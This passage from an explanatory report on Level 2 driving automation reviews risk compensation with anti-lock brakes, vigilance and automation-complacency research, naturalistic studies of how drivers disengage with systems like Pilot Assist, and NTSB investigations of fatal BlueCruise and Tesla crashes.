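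This history suggests that drivers don't always learn to use new aids easily, since many misunderstood anti-lock brakes for years. The authorities could respond with slogans and leaflets rather than a licence because the message was short and missing it did limited harm. A driver who had never heard the advice was still watching the road and still braked. Many people in the telephone survey also disliked the idea of long or compulsory information sessions when buying a car, so a course for Level 2 may be unpopular too.

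### Do drivers take more risks with better brakes?

A second worry about any safety aid is risk compensation. People who feel safer may drive less carefully, which offsets some of the benefit. In the best-known test, carried out in Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*) examined a strong version of the idea called risk homeostasis theory. It holds that people adjust their behaviour until they return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. If so, anti-lock brakes should not reduce crashes at all in the long run.

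The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes that were of the same make and otherwise identical. Random assignment matters because cautious people might be more likely to buy cars with better brakes, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of the drivers' caution in a comparison of ordinary owners. The team gathered data on accidents from 1981 to 1983, and on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

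Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, summarises the results in a literature review. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could have been chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, braked very hard more often, held their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of records from the same company, the two groups had similar accident rates, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

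Other studies have had similar results. On the route between Oslo and its airport, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left an average gap of 2.2 seconds to the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. Unlike the Munich team, the Oslo researchers observed drivers in the cabs they already had.

A test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford casts more doubt on the hope that training will solve the problem. They explained the benefits of anti-lock brakes to 40 people, half of whom then practised emergency stops for 30 minutes. Another 40 drove with standard brakes. The people who had practised hard braking with the anti-lock system drove faster afterwards, on wet and dry surfaces. The researchers thought that knowing about the brakes contributed more to this than the practice did. Either way, teaching drivers what a safety aid can do may also teach them how much more risk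 they can take.

The main evidence against risk compensation comes from NHTSA. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent cars fitted with recording equipment to 12 long-distance commuters for two months. For one month, the team disabled the anti-lock brakes by removing a fuse and hid every sign of them. The drivers thought they were helping to test the recording equipment. Speed, acceleration, following distance and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months.

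With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a modest change. It did detect the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so its measurements could pick up some effects. Another NHTSA study measured the speeds of passing cars on public roads in Ohio and used their number plates to identify which had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was again not significant.

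These results are easier to reconcile if compensation depends on drivers knowing about the aid and feeling what it does. Smiley and Rochford's drivers had just heard about their brakes. NHTSA's commuters had no particular reason to think about theirs, and in the telephone survey 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had the system. The strong theory still looks wrong, since crashes of all severities fell in cars with anti-lock brakes. But if drivers can adapt to brakes that they may feel working only a few times in the life of a car, they seem likely to adapt to a Level 2 system that they can see working for an hour every day.

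### Cruise control still leaves the steering

Cruise control is more like Level 2, because it takes over part of the driving continuously. The basic version only holds a set speed and does not respond to other vehicles, so the driver has to step in whenever traffic gets in the way. A car with cruise control set to 70 mph gains on a lorry doing 56 mph at about 6 metres a second, and from 100 metres back it would hit the lorry in 16 seconds. In any traffic the driver must intervene every few minutes, and this limitation is obvious from the first trip.

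Adaptive cruise control removes most of those interventions because it slows for the lorry by itself. It is also the first driver aid in the table that can mislead a driver about hazards, because it responds to only some of them. The Mach-E's 65 mph rule, for example, applied whether or not the car was also steering itself, so with adaptive cruise control alone, the car could fail to respond to a hazard ahead without warning the driver, just as it could with the full Level 2 system.

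Unlike Level 2, cruise control leaves the steering to drivers, which forces them to keep looking at the road. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on either side. At 30 metres a second (67 mph), a car pointing one degree off course moves sideways at about half a metre a second and reaches the lane line in about 1.6 seconds. At half a degree, it takes a little over three seconds.

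Drivers using cruise control still have to steer, so they cannot look away for long without the car wandering. Many do look at their phones, and they can stay in lane for a while using peripheral vision, but when they look up to correct the steering, they also see what is ahead. Every few seconds, the need to steer is a crude but free reminder that drivers cannot easily ignore.

### Lane-keeping and emergency braking

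"Lane-keeping" covers two different functions. Lane-keeping assistance briefly steers the car back when it is about to cross a line. A driver who relied on it to steer would soon find the car heading for one edge of the lane again, which is uncomfortable enough to discourage most people. It backs up a driver who is still steering, whereas lane centring steers all the time and so takes over one of the two continuous control tasks. A third function, lane-departure warning, only alerts the driver.

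It is hard to measure how many crashes these aids prevent because, as GDV's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) points out, accident databases don't include the accidents a system avoided. GDV, the German insurers' association, instead compares the pattern of crashes in cars with and without a system. The US data-sharing project PARTS does much the same, with a method close to the one in the anti-lock studies. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines carmakers' records of each car's equipment with police reports from 16 states.

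The table gives the estimated reduction in the type of crash each aid should prevent: hitting the vehicle ahead for automatic emergency braking, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist for the pedestrian version, and running off the road with no other vehicle involved for the lane functions. "Not clear" means the result could be due to chance.

| Equipment | All crashes of that type | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
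|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 9% (injury crashes only) | 8% | 10% |
| Lane-departure warning only | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear |
| Warning and lane-keeping assistance | 5% | 9% | Not clear |
| Warning, lane-keeping assistance and lane centring | 4% | 11% | 12% |

Automatic emergency braking stands out, and it has improved. It reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 46% in 2015–2017 models and by 52% in 2021–2023 models. The result doesn't seem to depend on the method, since NHTSA says an analysis using vehicles' actual mileage produced an estimate of 50%, compared with 48% from the established method.

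The lane functions do much less. Adding lane centring to lane-keeping assistance made no visible difference to run-off-road crashes as a whole (4% against 5%). This comparison has a serious weakness, because PARTS knew which cars had the equipment but not whether it was on when they crashed. Drivers have to switch lane centring on, and many run-off-road crashes may happen on roads where nobody would use it. The figures therefore don't show crash rates for Level 2 systems in use.

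The 49% doesn't measure how well emergency braking would protect a driver who had stopped watching, because the people in those cars were mostly driving normally and the system caught some of their lapses. Suppose that drivers who watch the road would hit the vehicle ahead once in 100,000 miles without emergency braking, and that the system prevents half of those crashes. If drivers watched so little that they got into danger ten times as often, and the system still prevented half of the crashes, they would crash five times as often as attentive drivers with no emergency braking.

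Automatic emergency braking might also work less well in some conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for situations in which cars with a given aid make up an unexpectedly large share of the crashes it should prevent. For braking, these included crashes with older drivers, on curved roads and on wintry surfaces. For lane assistance, they included crashes with drivers aged 65 and over and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. PARTS presents these associations as possible weaknesses to investigate, not as proof. But they give drivers no reason to expect one automatic system to make up for another's failures.

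### How far the comparison goes

Many drivers misunderstood anti-lock brakes, including drivers who owned them, and some changed how they drove because of them. Level 2 is much harder to understand, so there is no reason to expect drivers to do better with it. The fact that regulators never required a licence for anti-lock brakes shows that they could tolerate this misunderstanding, not that every driver coped.

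Level 2 differs from these systems in its effect on the driver's attention. Anti-lock brakes and emergency braking don't change ordinary driving. Cruise control alone leaves the driver to steer, and lane centring alone leaves the driver to control speed. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, so the driver loses the last continuous control task and the feedback from it that would expose a long look away within seconds. In a month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, drivers became more disengaged with a Level 2 system than with adaptive cruise control alone.

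This is why a driver's safe record with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, used separately, is a misleading guide to how safely they will use the two together. They may have used each one safely for ten years because they still had to either steer or control the speed, which kept their eyes on the road. That gave them no practice at watching a car that does both.

The remedy for anti-lock brakes, teaching drivers to "Stomp, stay, and steer," is also unlikely to work for Level 2. Drivers with anti-lock brakes needed to learn one action for an emergency they had already noticed. A Level 2 driver must first notice the emergency, perhaps after an hour in which nothing happened.

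## How well do people supervise a system that rarely fails?

A Level 2 driver has to watch for an event that may not happen for weeks, while the car handles nearly everything else. Psychologists have studied similar jobs since the 1940s, first among radar operators and later among pilots and chemical plant staff, and the results are discouraging. Studies of people driving real Level 2 cars are more mixed, and one of the best known is based on very little driving.

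### Watching for something that seldom happens

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in small, regular steps. Now and then it made a double step, which they had to report. After half an hour their detection rate had dropped by about 10%, and it kept falling, but more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

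*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, yet a manufacturer can do little else in an owner's manual. Drivers get little feedback in a Level 2 car, because a driver who looks up after five seconds and sees a clear road learns only that looking away was fine.

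Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, in which everything a person sees gives some amount of evidence that the target is there, and the person responds when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the gap between the average evidence with and without a target, divided by the spread:

d′ = (mean with target − mean without target) / standard deviation

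If sensitivity (d′) falls, people find it harder to tell targets from everything else. If they raise their threshold instead, they see as well as before but wait for stronger evidence before responding, so they report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold had moved, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity had dropped. The review adds the simpler possibility that people stop paying attention part of the time.

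Drivers might fail to respond to a stopped car in time for quite different reasons. One doesn't pick it out, another sees it but waits to be sure, and a third is thinking about work.

Rare targets are also harder to catch, however long someone has been watching. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disc. These rows made up 2% to 36% of the total, and people detected a smaller share of them when they were rarer. A more reliable Level 2 system fails less often, so drivers are probably more likely to miss each failure.

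Something similar happens in driving simulators, even though a road is more interesting than a dial and other traffic gives drivers reasons to keep looking. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which reviews 59 studies, describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers had to tell dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. With a Level 2 system on, drivers got worse at this as the drive went on, and towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that weren't there. In manual driving, false alarms became less common over time. The rise in false alarms alongside poorer discrimination suggests a loss of sensitivity, because a higher threshold for reporting hazards would have reduced false alarms.

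### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied Mackworth's work to industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that they could not work out how to automate, including checking that the automation works. Bainbridge considered this checking impossible because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring.

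Her half-hour limit is stricter than Mackworth's results support, because his watchers still caught most of the double steps late in the session. But catching most failures isn't good enough in driving, where one miss can kill someone. Her conclusion about alarms also applies directly to Level 2, where the driver has to catch failures that trigger no alarm.

Bainbridge raised other problems that also apply to cars. Automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which a car smoothly following the wrong line on the road does not do. She also warned that operators lose manual skill when they don't use it, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. She wrote that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible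 for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already controlling the process.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 24 people overtook traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. When drivers shared the steering, they had a larger time margin before a collision, as Bainbridge would have predicted. They also reacted sooner, but that difference is hard to interpret because the researchers defined the driver's first response differently in the two modes. The researchers treat the results as preliminary because all the participants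 came from one university community.

### Automation complacency

Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is automation complacency, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance.

Participants in one study flew a simulated aircraft in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch the faults it missed. For some participants, the system handled a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant.

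Participants detected failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was. They did badly when they had other work and the system seemed predictable. This suggests that a driver with nothing else to do might supervise a Level 2 system well for a while. But many drivers have a phone within reach, and carmakers try to make their systems behave consistently. The simulated automation also failed every few minutes, which gave participants far more practice at catching failures than any driver gets.

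### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them driving. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, which requires hands on the wheel. Ten others drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only.

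The published figures have since changed because the researchers found errors in how they had coded the Volvo footage. They recoded all of it and left out the Range Rover drivers, whose footage had not been through the same checks. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Signs of disengagement included handling a phone, adjusting the console controls and letting go of the wheel.

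In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed those ten drivers again as group A and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and 139 hours on motorway-type roads. Volvo updated the software between groups; among other changes, the automatic steering stayed active on more stretches of road. The table shows the share of time drivers had their hands and eyes on something other than driving, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming.

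| Group and weeks | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

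Drivers in groups A and B were careful with Pilot Assist at first and multitasked less than when driving manually, but by the second fortnight they multitasked more. From the beginning, group C multitasked about twice as much with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. Drivers' behavior changed less, and less consistently, with adaptive cruise control alone.

Some of these results are uncertain because they come from very little driving, as the last column shows. Group A's behaviour in weeks 3 and 4 comes from a single hour of Pilot Assist driving, shared among ten people. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes. The figure of 17 seems to compare this with manual driving in the same fortnight. Compared with Pilot Assist at the start, Reagan and colleagues put the increase in the odds at a little under ten times. The threefold rise in side activities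 has a 95% confidence interval that runs from no change to an elevenfold increase. Group B's late increase amounts to about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar tasks.

Group C provides better evidence, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist. But its drivers spent 9% of their total driving time holding a phone and only 0.5% manipulating one, and a driver holding a phone may still be looking at the road. The gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving was also statistically clear only in the first two weeks. In the next two weeks, the gap was still large in the raw percentages but not in the model that adjusted for differences between drivers, perhaps because a few drivers accounted for much of it.

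Group C may have relaxed so soon because its drivers spent a lot of time on the kind of road where the system works well, according to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study. Group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. Its drivers were also introduced to the car differently, so the explanation remains a guess.

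These findings don't show that the drivers were less safe overall. A driver who eats a sandwich while the car keeps its lane and its distance may be in less danger than one who eats while steering. Reagan and colleagues agree that this should be true, all else being equal, but note that nobody has demonstrated it.

### What owners say

Owners who use these systems regularly may behave differently from volunteers in a borrowed Volvo. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems for IIHS. 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

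Drivers may not do everything they feel comfortable doing, and people who buy a Tesla probably differ from people who buy a Nissan in ways unrelated to the software. Super Cruise is also hands-free and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, so some of its users may have felt comfortable because they trusted the car to alert them if they stopped paying attention. Still, about half of the regular users of one system were comfortable with something the maker's instructions rule out.

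Experience also seems to matter. The Department for Transport review cites a study by Dunn and colleagues (2021) in which drivers used to Level 2 were nearly twice as likely to do something else with the system on as when driving manually. Drivers new to it did other things less often with the system on than when driving manually. Groups A and B showed the same pattern. In another survey in the review, 1% of users admitted to sleeping at least occasionally with the system on.

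### A study that found less to worry about

The most careful evidence on the other side is *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023), a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US non-profit research body. The researchers lent Level 2 cars to 30 commuters who had never used Level 2 before, for six to eight weeks. The cars were Teslas, Volvos, Nissans and one Cadillac. On the motorway part of the trip, drivers could use the system whenever they felt comfortable, and did so more than 70% of the time.

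The researchers told the drivers not to use the system on one randomly chosen day each week. This gives a fairer comparison than most road studies have. Drivers tend to switch the system on in easy conditions, when they might also be more willing to send a text. Comparing those stretches with the ones they chose to drive manually mixes up the effect of the system with the effect of the road. A whole day without the system includes both easy and hard stretches. The people who coded the 297 hours of video covered the part of the screen that showed whether the system was on.

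| Behaviour with the system on | Compared with stretches the driver chose to drive manually | Compared with days without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | More | No clear difference |
| Fidgeting | More | No clear difference |
| Text messaging | More | No clear difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |
| All secondary tasks together | More | No clear difference |

With the better comparison, only radio listening increased. Drivers used their phones more over the weeks, but this happened with and without the system, so they may have been getting used to the car. They also used the system less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. Cooper and colleagues call this "functional vigilance", meaning drivers stay aware enough of the road to know when to take over.

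However, the cars issued more frequent warnings over the weeks. For all but one of the 30 drivers, these warnings came when the driver applied too little force to the wheel. The increase therefore mostly reflects drivers holding the wheel less, and it doesn't measure whether they were also watching the road less. Some drivers hardly ever got a warning, while others got almost two a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence with a light push on the wheel.

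Other parts of the same project gave more mixed results. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, tested the drivers on set routes before and after the weeks of commuting. At first, the drivers seemed to pay more attention to the driving with the system on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks, their attention with the system on had dropped significantly on the simpler motorway, though measurements of brain activity showed no such fall. In questionnaires, drivers said that with the system on they did more things unrelated to driving and felt increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander, which is hard to spot on video.

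### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains a good part of the disagreement. Reagan and colleagues compared Pilot Assist with whatever stretches their drivers chose to drive manually, and the Utah team also found more texting and more secondary tasks when it made that comparison. Some of the increase in the Volvo study may therefore come from drivers using Pilot Assist on easy roads, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Groups A and B were just as free to choose when to use Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, yet they did fewer secondary tasks with it then.

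The two teams also classified behaviors differently. IIHS counted eating, drinking and grooming as distractions, whereas the Utah team counted eating, drinking and touching the face or hair as fidgeting. The Utah team would therefore not have counted most of Group B's late increase as secondary tasks. Neither team's video coding measured how long drivers looked away from the road.

Studies that do track the eyes tend to find that drivers pay less attention to the road with Level 2 on. Most of those in the Department for Transport review recorded more glances off the road or fewer mirror checks. In one exception, Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot engaged. People can also look away without having anything else to do. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people in a simulator were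 given no side task, yet in automated mode they looked for long periods at a tablet showing what the car was doing. A study that recorded only side tasks such as phone use or eating would have missed this. The simulated car was Level 3, so its drivers had more excuse to look away than Level 2 drivers would.

Drivers' attention also depends on how new the system is to them. The Department for Transport review found that drivers stayed as engaged as in manual driving only in studies on real roads with people who had never used the automation before. A first drive in a car that steers itself is exciting and slightly frightening, but those feelings fade.

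Level 2's effect on fatigue may depend on the time of day. Ahlström and colleagues (2021), also in the review, found that Level 2 made drivers sleepier mainly at night, when they were already tired, and had little or no effect by day. The Utah team filmed only in daylight, so its finding of no added fatigue may not hold at night.

Finally, all these drivers knew that a camera was filming them, and 30 people is a small sample for detecting anything but a large effect, so the lack of a clear difference in Utah doesn't rule out a modest one. Overall, the evidence suggests that many drivers supervise a Level 2 system less closely as they get used to it, though some relax almost at once and others hardly at all.

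### Looking is not supervising

Drivers can fail to supervise the system even while watching the road. Those who crashed in the Swedish test-track experiment described earlier were looking straight at the object, and nearly all of them had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues, who ran the experiment, also tested reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel. The reminders got drivers to do both but did not prevent those crashes.

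This could happen to a sensible driver. For the first second or so after a Level 2 car detects an obstacle, the driver can't tell that it has, because the car is still driving towards it. A driver who always brakes before the car does will soon question whether the system is useful, but waiting to see whether the car will brake uses up 33 metres of stopping distance each second at 75 mph. In signal detection theory, experience with a good system raises the driver's threshold for stepping in.

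Telling drivers to stay ready doesn't reliably keep them attentive. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2023) in which researchers told drivers to watch for a failure, but the drivers took up side tasks and didn't recover when an unexpected failure occurred.

These drivers' failure also limits what the road studies can show. In all of them, a driver filmed with both eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel would count as attentive. But supervising also requires the driver to expect that the car might do nothing, and to have decided in advance to act if that happens.

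### When a better system is not safer

The earlier estimate of how often drivers meet a missed hazard while looking away kept their inattention fixed. Letting it change can reverse the benefit of a better system. In the simplest model,

unsupervised failures per km = failure rate × share of time inattentive

Suppose a system has one serious failure every 1,000 km and its driver is inattentive 5% of the time. Then

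1/1,000 × 0.05 = 1/20,000

or one unsupervised failure every 20,000 km. Now suppose an update halves the failure rate, and the driver, who notices the improvement, becomes inattentive 15% of the time:

1/2,000 × 0.15 ≈ 1/13,300

In this invented example, the system is twice as good, but the driver encounters an unsupervised failure 50% more often. A threefold rise in inattention is not far-fetched. Side activities with Pilot Assist roughly tripled in groups A and B within a month, although they started from unusually low levels and the software had not improved.

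In this model, an update increases risk whenever inattention grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If drivers start out inattentive 5% of the time, inattention can grow at most twentyfold, to 100%. If the failure rate falls by more than that, the driver is safer even if they never pay attention. The dangerous systems are therefore those reliable enough that people stop watching but still too unreliable to run unsupervised.

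In the model, a driver who is watching always steps in, but in the Swedish experiment some did not. Suppose attentive drivers fail to act in one case in ten. Before the update, the share of failures that nobody corrects is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, or one uncorrected failure every 6,900 km. After the update, it is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235, or one every 8,500 km. Under this assumption the update makes the car safer, because it also halves the number of failures that attentive drivers would have mishandled. But if the update also makes attentive drivers more trusting, so that they fail to act in two cases out of ten, there is an uncorrected failure every 6,250 km, which is worse than before the update.

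Both versions also assume that the system is equally likely to fail whether or not the driver is attentive. The Utah drivers switched it off more often in difficult conditions, where it is probably most likely to fail, which would make the true figures better. Failures to handle hazards such as a broken-down car on an empty motorway would make them worse, because drivers feel safest looking away there.

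## What do crash investigations and crash rates show?

Drivers who look away from the road while using a Level 2 system usually don't crash, because the system rarely misses a hazard at that moment. Investigators study crashes in which both happened at once, often using second-by-second data on the driver and the car. Their reports can explain how such crashes happen, but crash rates are needed to show how common they are, and the published rates for Level 2 systems have serious gaps.

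### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E along Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, without braking or swerving, killing the Honda's driver.

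The Ford's driver-facing camera recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash. The table shows the NTSB's glance times and the distances calculated from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 m |
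| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The three glances at the road lasted one second in total. Only the first came early enough for braking to slow the car much before impact. With a 1.5-second reaction time and firm braking, a driver who noticed the Honda at 120 metres would still have hit it, but at about 26 mph. A driver who reacted at the second glance would have reached the Honda almost before the brakes came on.

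The driver had missed better chances to avoid the crash before that. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second warning, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. If he had kept his eyes on the road after that, he would have had about four seconds to spare. He spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The monitoring software still classified him as attentive in the last five seconds because each brief glance at the road restarted its timer.

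The driver later told Ford that he had been "definitely paying attention to the road". He may well have believed it, since he had looked up every second or two. His last three looks at the screen each lasted no more than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends that carmakers design in-car displays to require. But he never looked at the road long enough to recognize the shape ahead as a stationary car.

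Another driver, in a Chevrolet Cruze without cruise control, had just managed to avoid the Honda. She saw the stopped car late and changed lanes quickly. So even a driver who was watching could avoid it only with difficulty.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which came from relying too much on the automation. It listed two contributing factors: the inability of the car's systems, including automatic emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda, and the place where the Honda had stopped, possibly because its driver was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated.

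### Philadelphia, eight days later

At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E, also in hands-free mode, through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out.

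From a hospital test, the NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 limit. A later test also found cannabis. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. She was not on a call, and investigators could not access the phone to check whether she was using an app. The monitoring software recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds because the object was in the same direction.

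Her speed also took away most of the time she might have had. At 71 mph, the view around that bend left her just over a second to spare, as calculated earlier. At 45 mph, a car needs only 59 metres to stop, so she would have had five seconds to spare. She may have had less time at either speed, because a car ahead of her swerved around the Elantra at the last moment and could have been hiding it.

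The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by a phone. It again linked the distraction to overreliance on the automation, and this time also to misuse. Her speed and Ford's design also contributed. The Mach-E has a cruise control mode that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise works without it. Even with that mode on, drivers can set it to as much as 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph in these roadworks.

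This crash is weaker evidence about Level 2 than the San Antonio crash, because a drunk driver going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone at 3 a.m. might have hit those cars in any vehicle. BlueCruise probably made it easier for her to use a phone, because it kept the car in its lane.

Better emergency braking might have made both crashes less deadly. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet (44 metres) away, roughly the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Those figures would not apply to the two people outside their cars in Philadelphia.

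### Did the drivers lack knowledge or attention?

Extra licensing could help drivers who do not know what a Level 2 system requires, but it is much less clear that it could help those who know and look away anyway. The San Antonio driver appears to have been in the second group. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and he showed in speaking to Ford that he understood the system. He held a valid licence and had no record of crashes or moving violations. The NTSB ruled out both licensing and unfamiliarity as factors.

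A course might have taught the driver about the Mach-E's 65 mph rule, which was not in the manual. But he would still have had to watch the road, and the car had alerted him to do so eight seconds before the crash.

It is less clear whether the Philadelphia driver understood the system. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which might suggest that she did not. The Ford was registered to someone with the same surname, and the NTSB could not establish how much experience she had with it. The NTSB nevertheless states that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash. The evidence from San Antonio supports that conclusion, but it seems too strong for Philadelphia. Even so, she was already forbidden to drive drunk or speed under her ordinary licence, so a second licence with more rules would probably not have stopped her.

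The NTSB had investigated four earlier Level 2 crashes, all involving Teslas:

- **Williston, Florida (2016).** This was the first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.
- **Mountain View, California (2018).** The driver was playing a game on his phone with the Level 2 system on.
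- **Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida.** In both cases the driver failed to respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to deal with.

In all four crashes, the NTSB attributed the driver's inattention to overreliance on the automation, and it says unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor. It argues that familiarity may even add to the problem. A manual or a dealer's demonstration gives drivers their first idea of what the system can do, but they revise that idea each time the car handles a situation without their help.

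In Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach, investigators inferred that the driver had disengaged mainly from the lack of any response. That evidence is ambiguous, because some drivers on the Swedish test track looked straight at an obstacle and did nothing, expecting the car to act. Unless a camera had recorded the driver's eyes, a crash like that would look much the same afterwards as one involving a disengaged driver. The test-track drivers had seen the hazard and had been warned that the car might not respond, so their mistake doesn't fit neatly under either heading.

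Six crashes are also a small and unusual sample. The NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, and nobody investigates the trips on which a driver looked up in time or the car prevented a collision. These cases show that experienced, licensed drivers can fail at supervision, with fatal results, but we need counts of crashes and miles driven to tell whether cars with Level 2 crash more or less often than others.

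### The IIHS comparison

The best-known attempt is IIHS's *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), which compared cars with a Level 2 system to similar cars with only crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Cicchino used police reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022, and estimated mileage from odometer readings.

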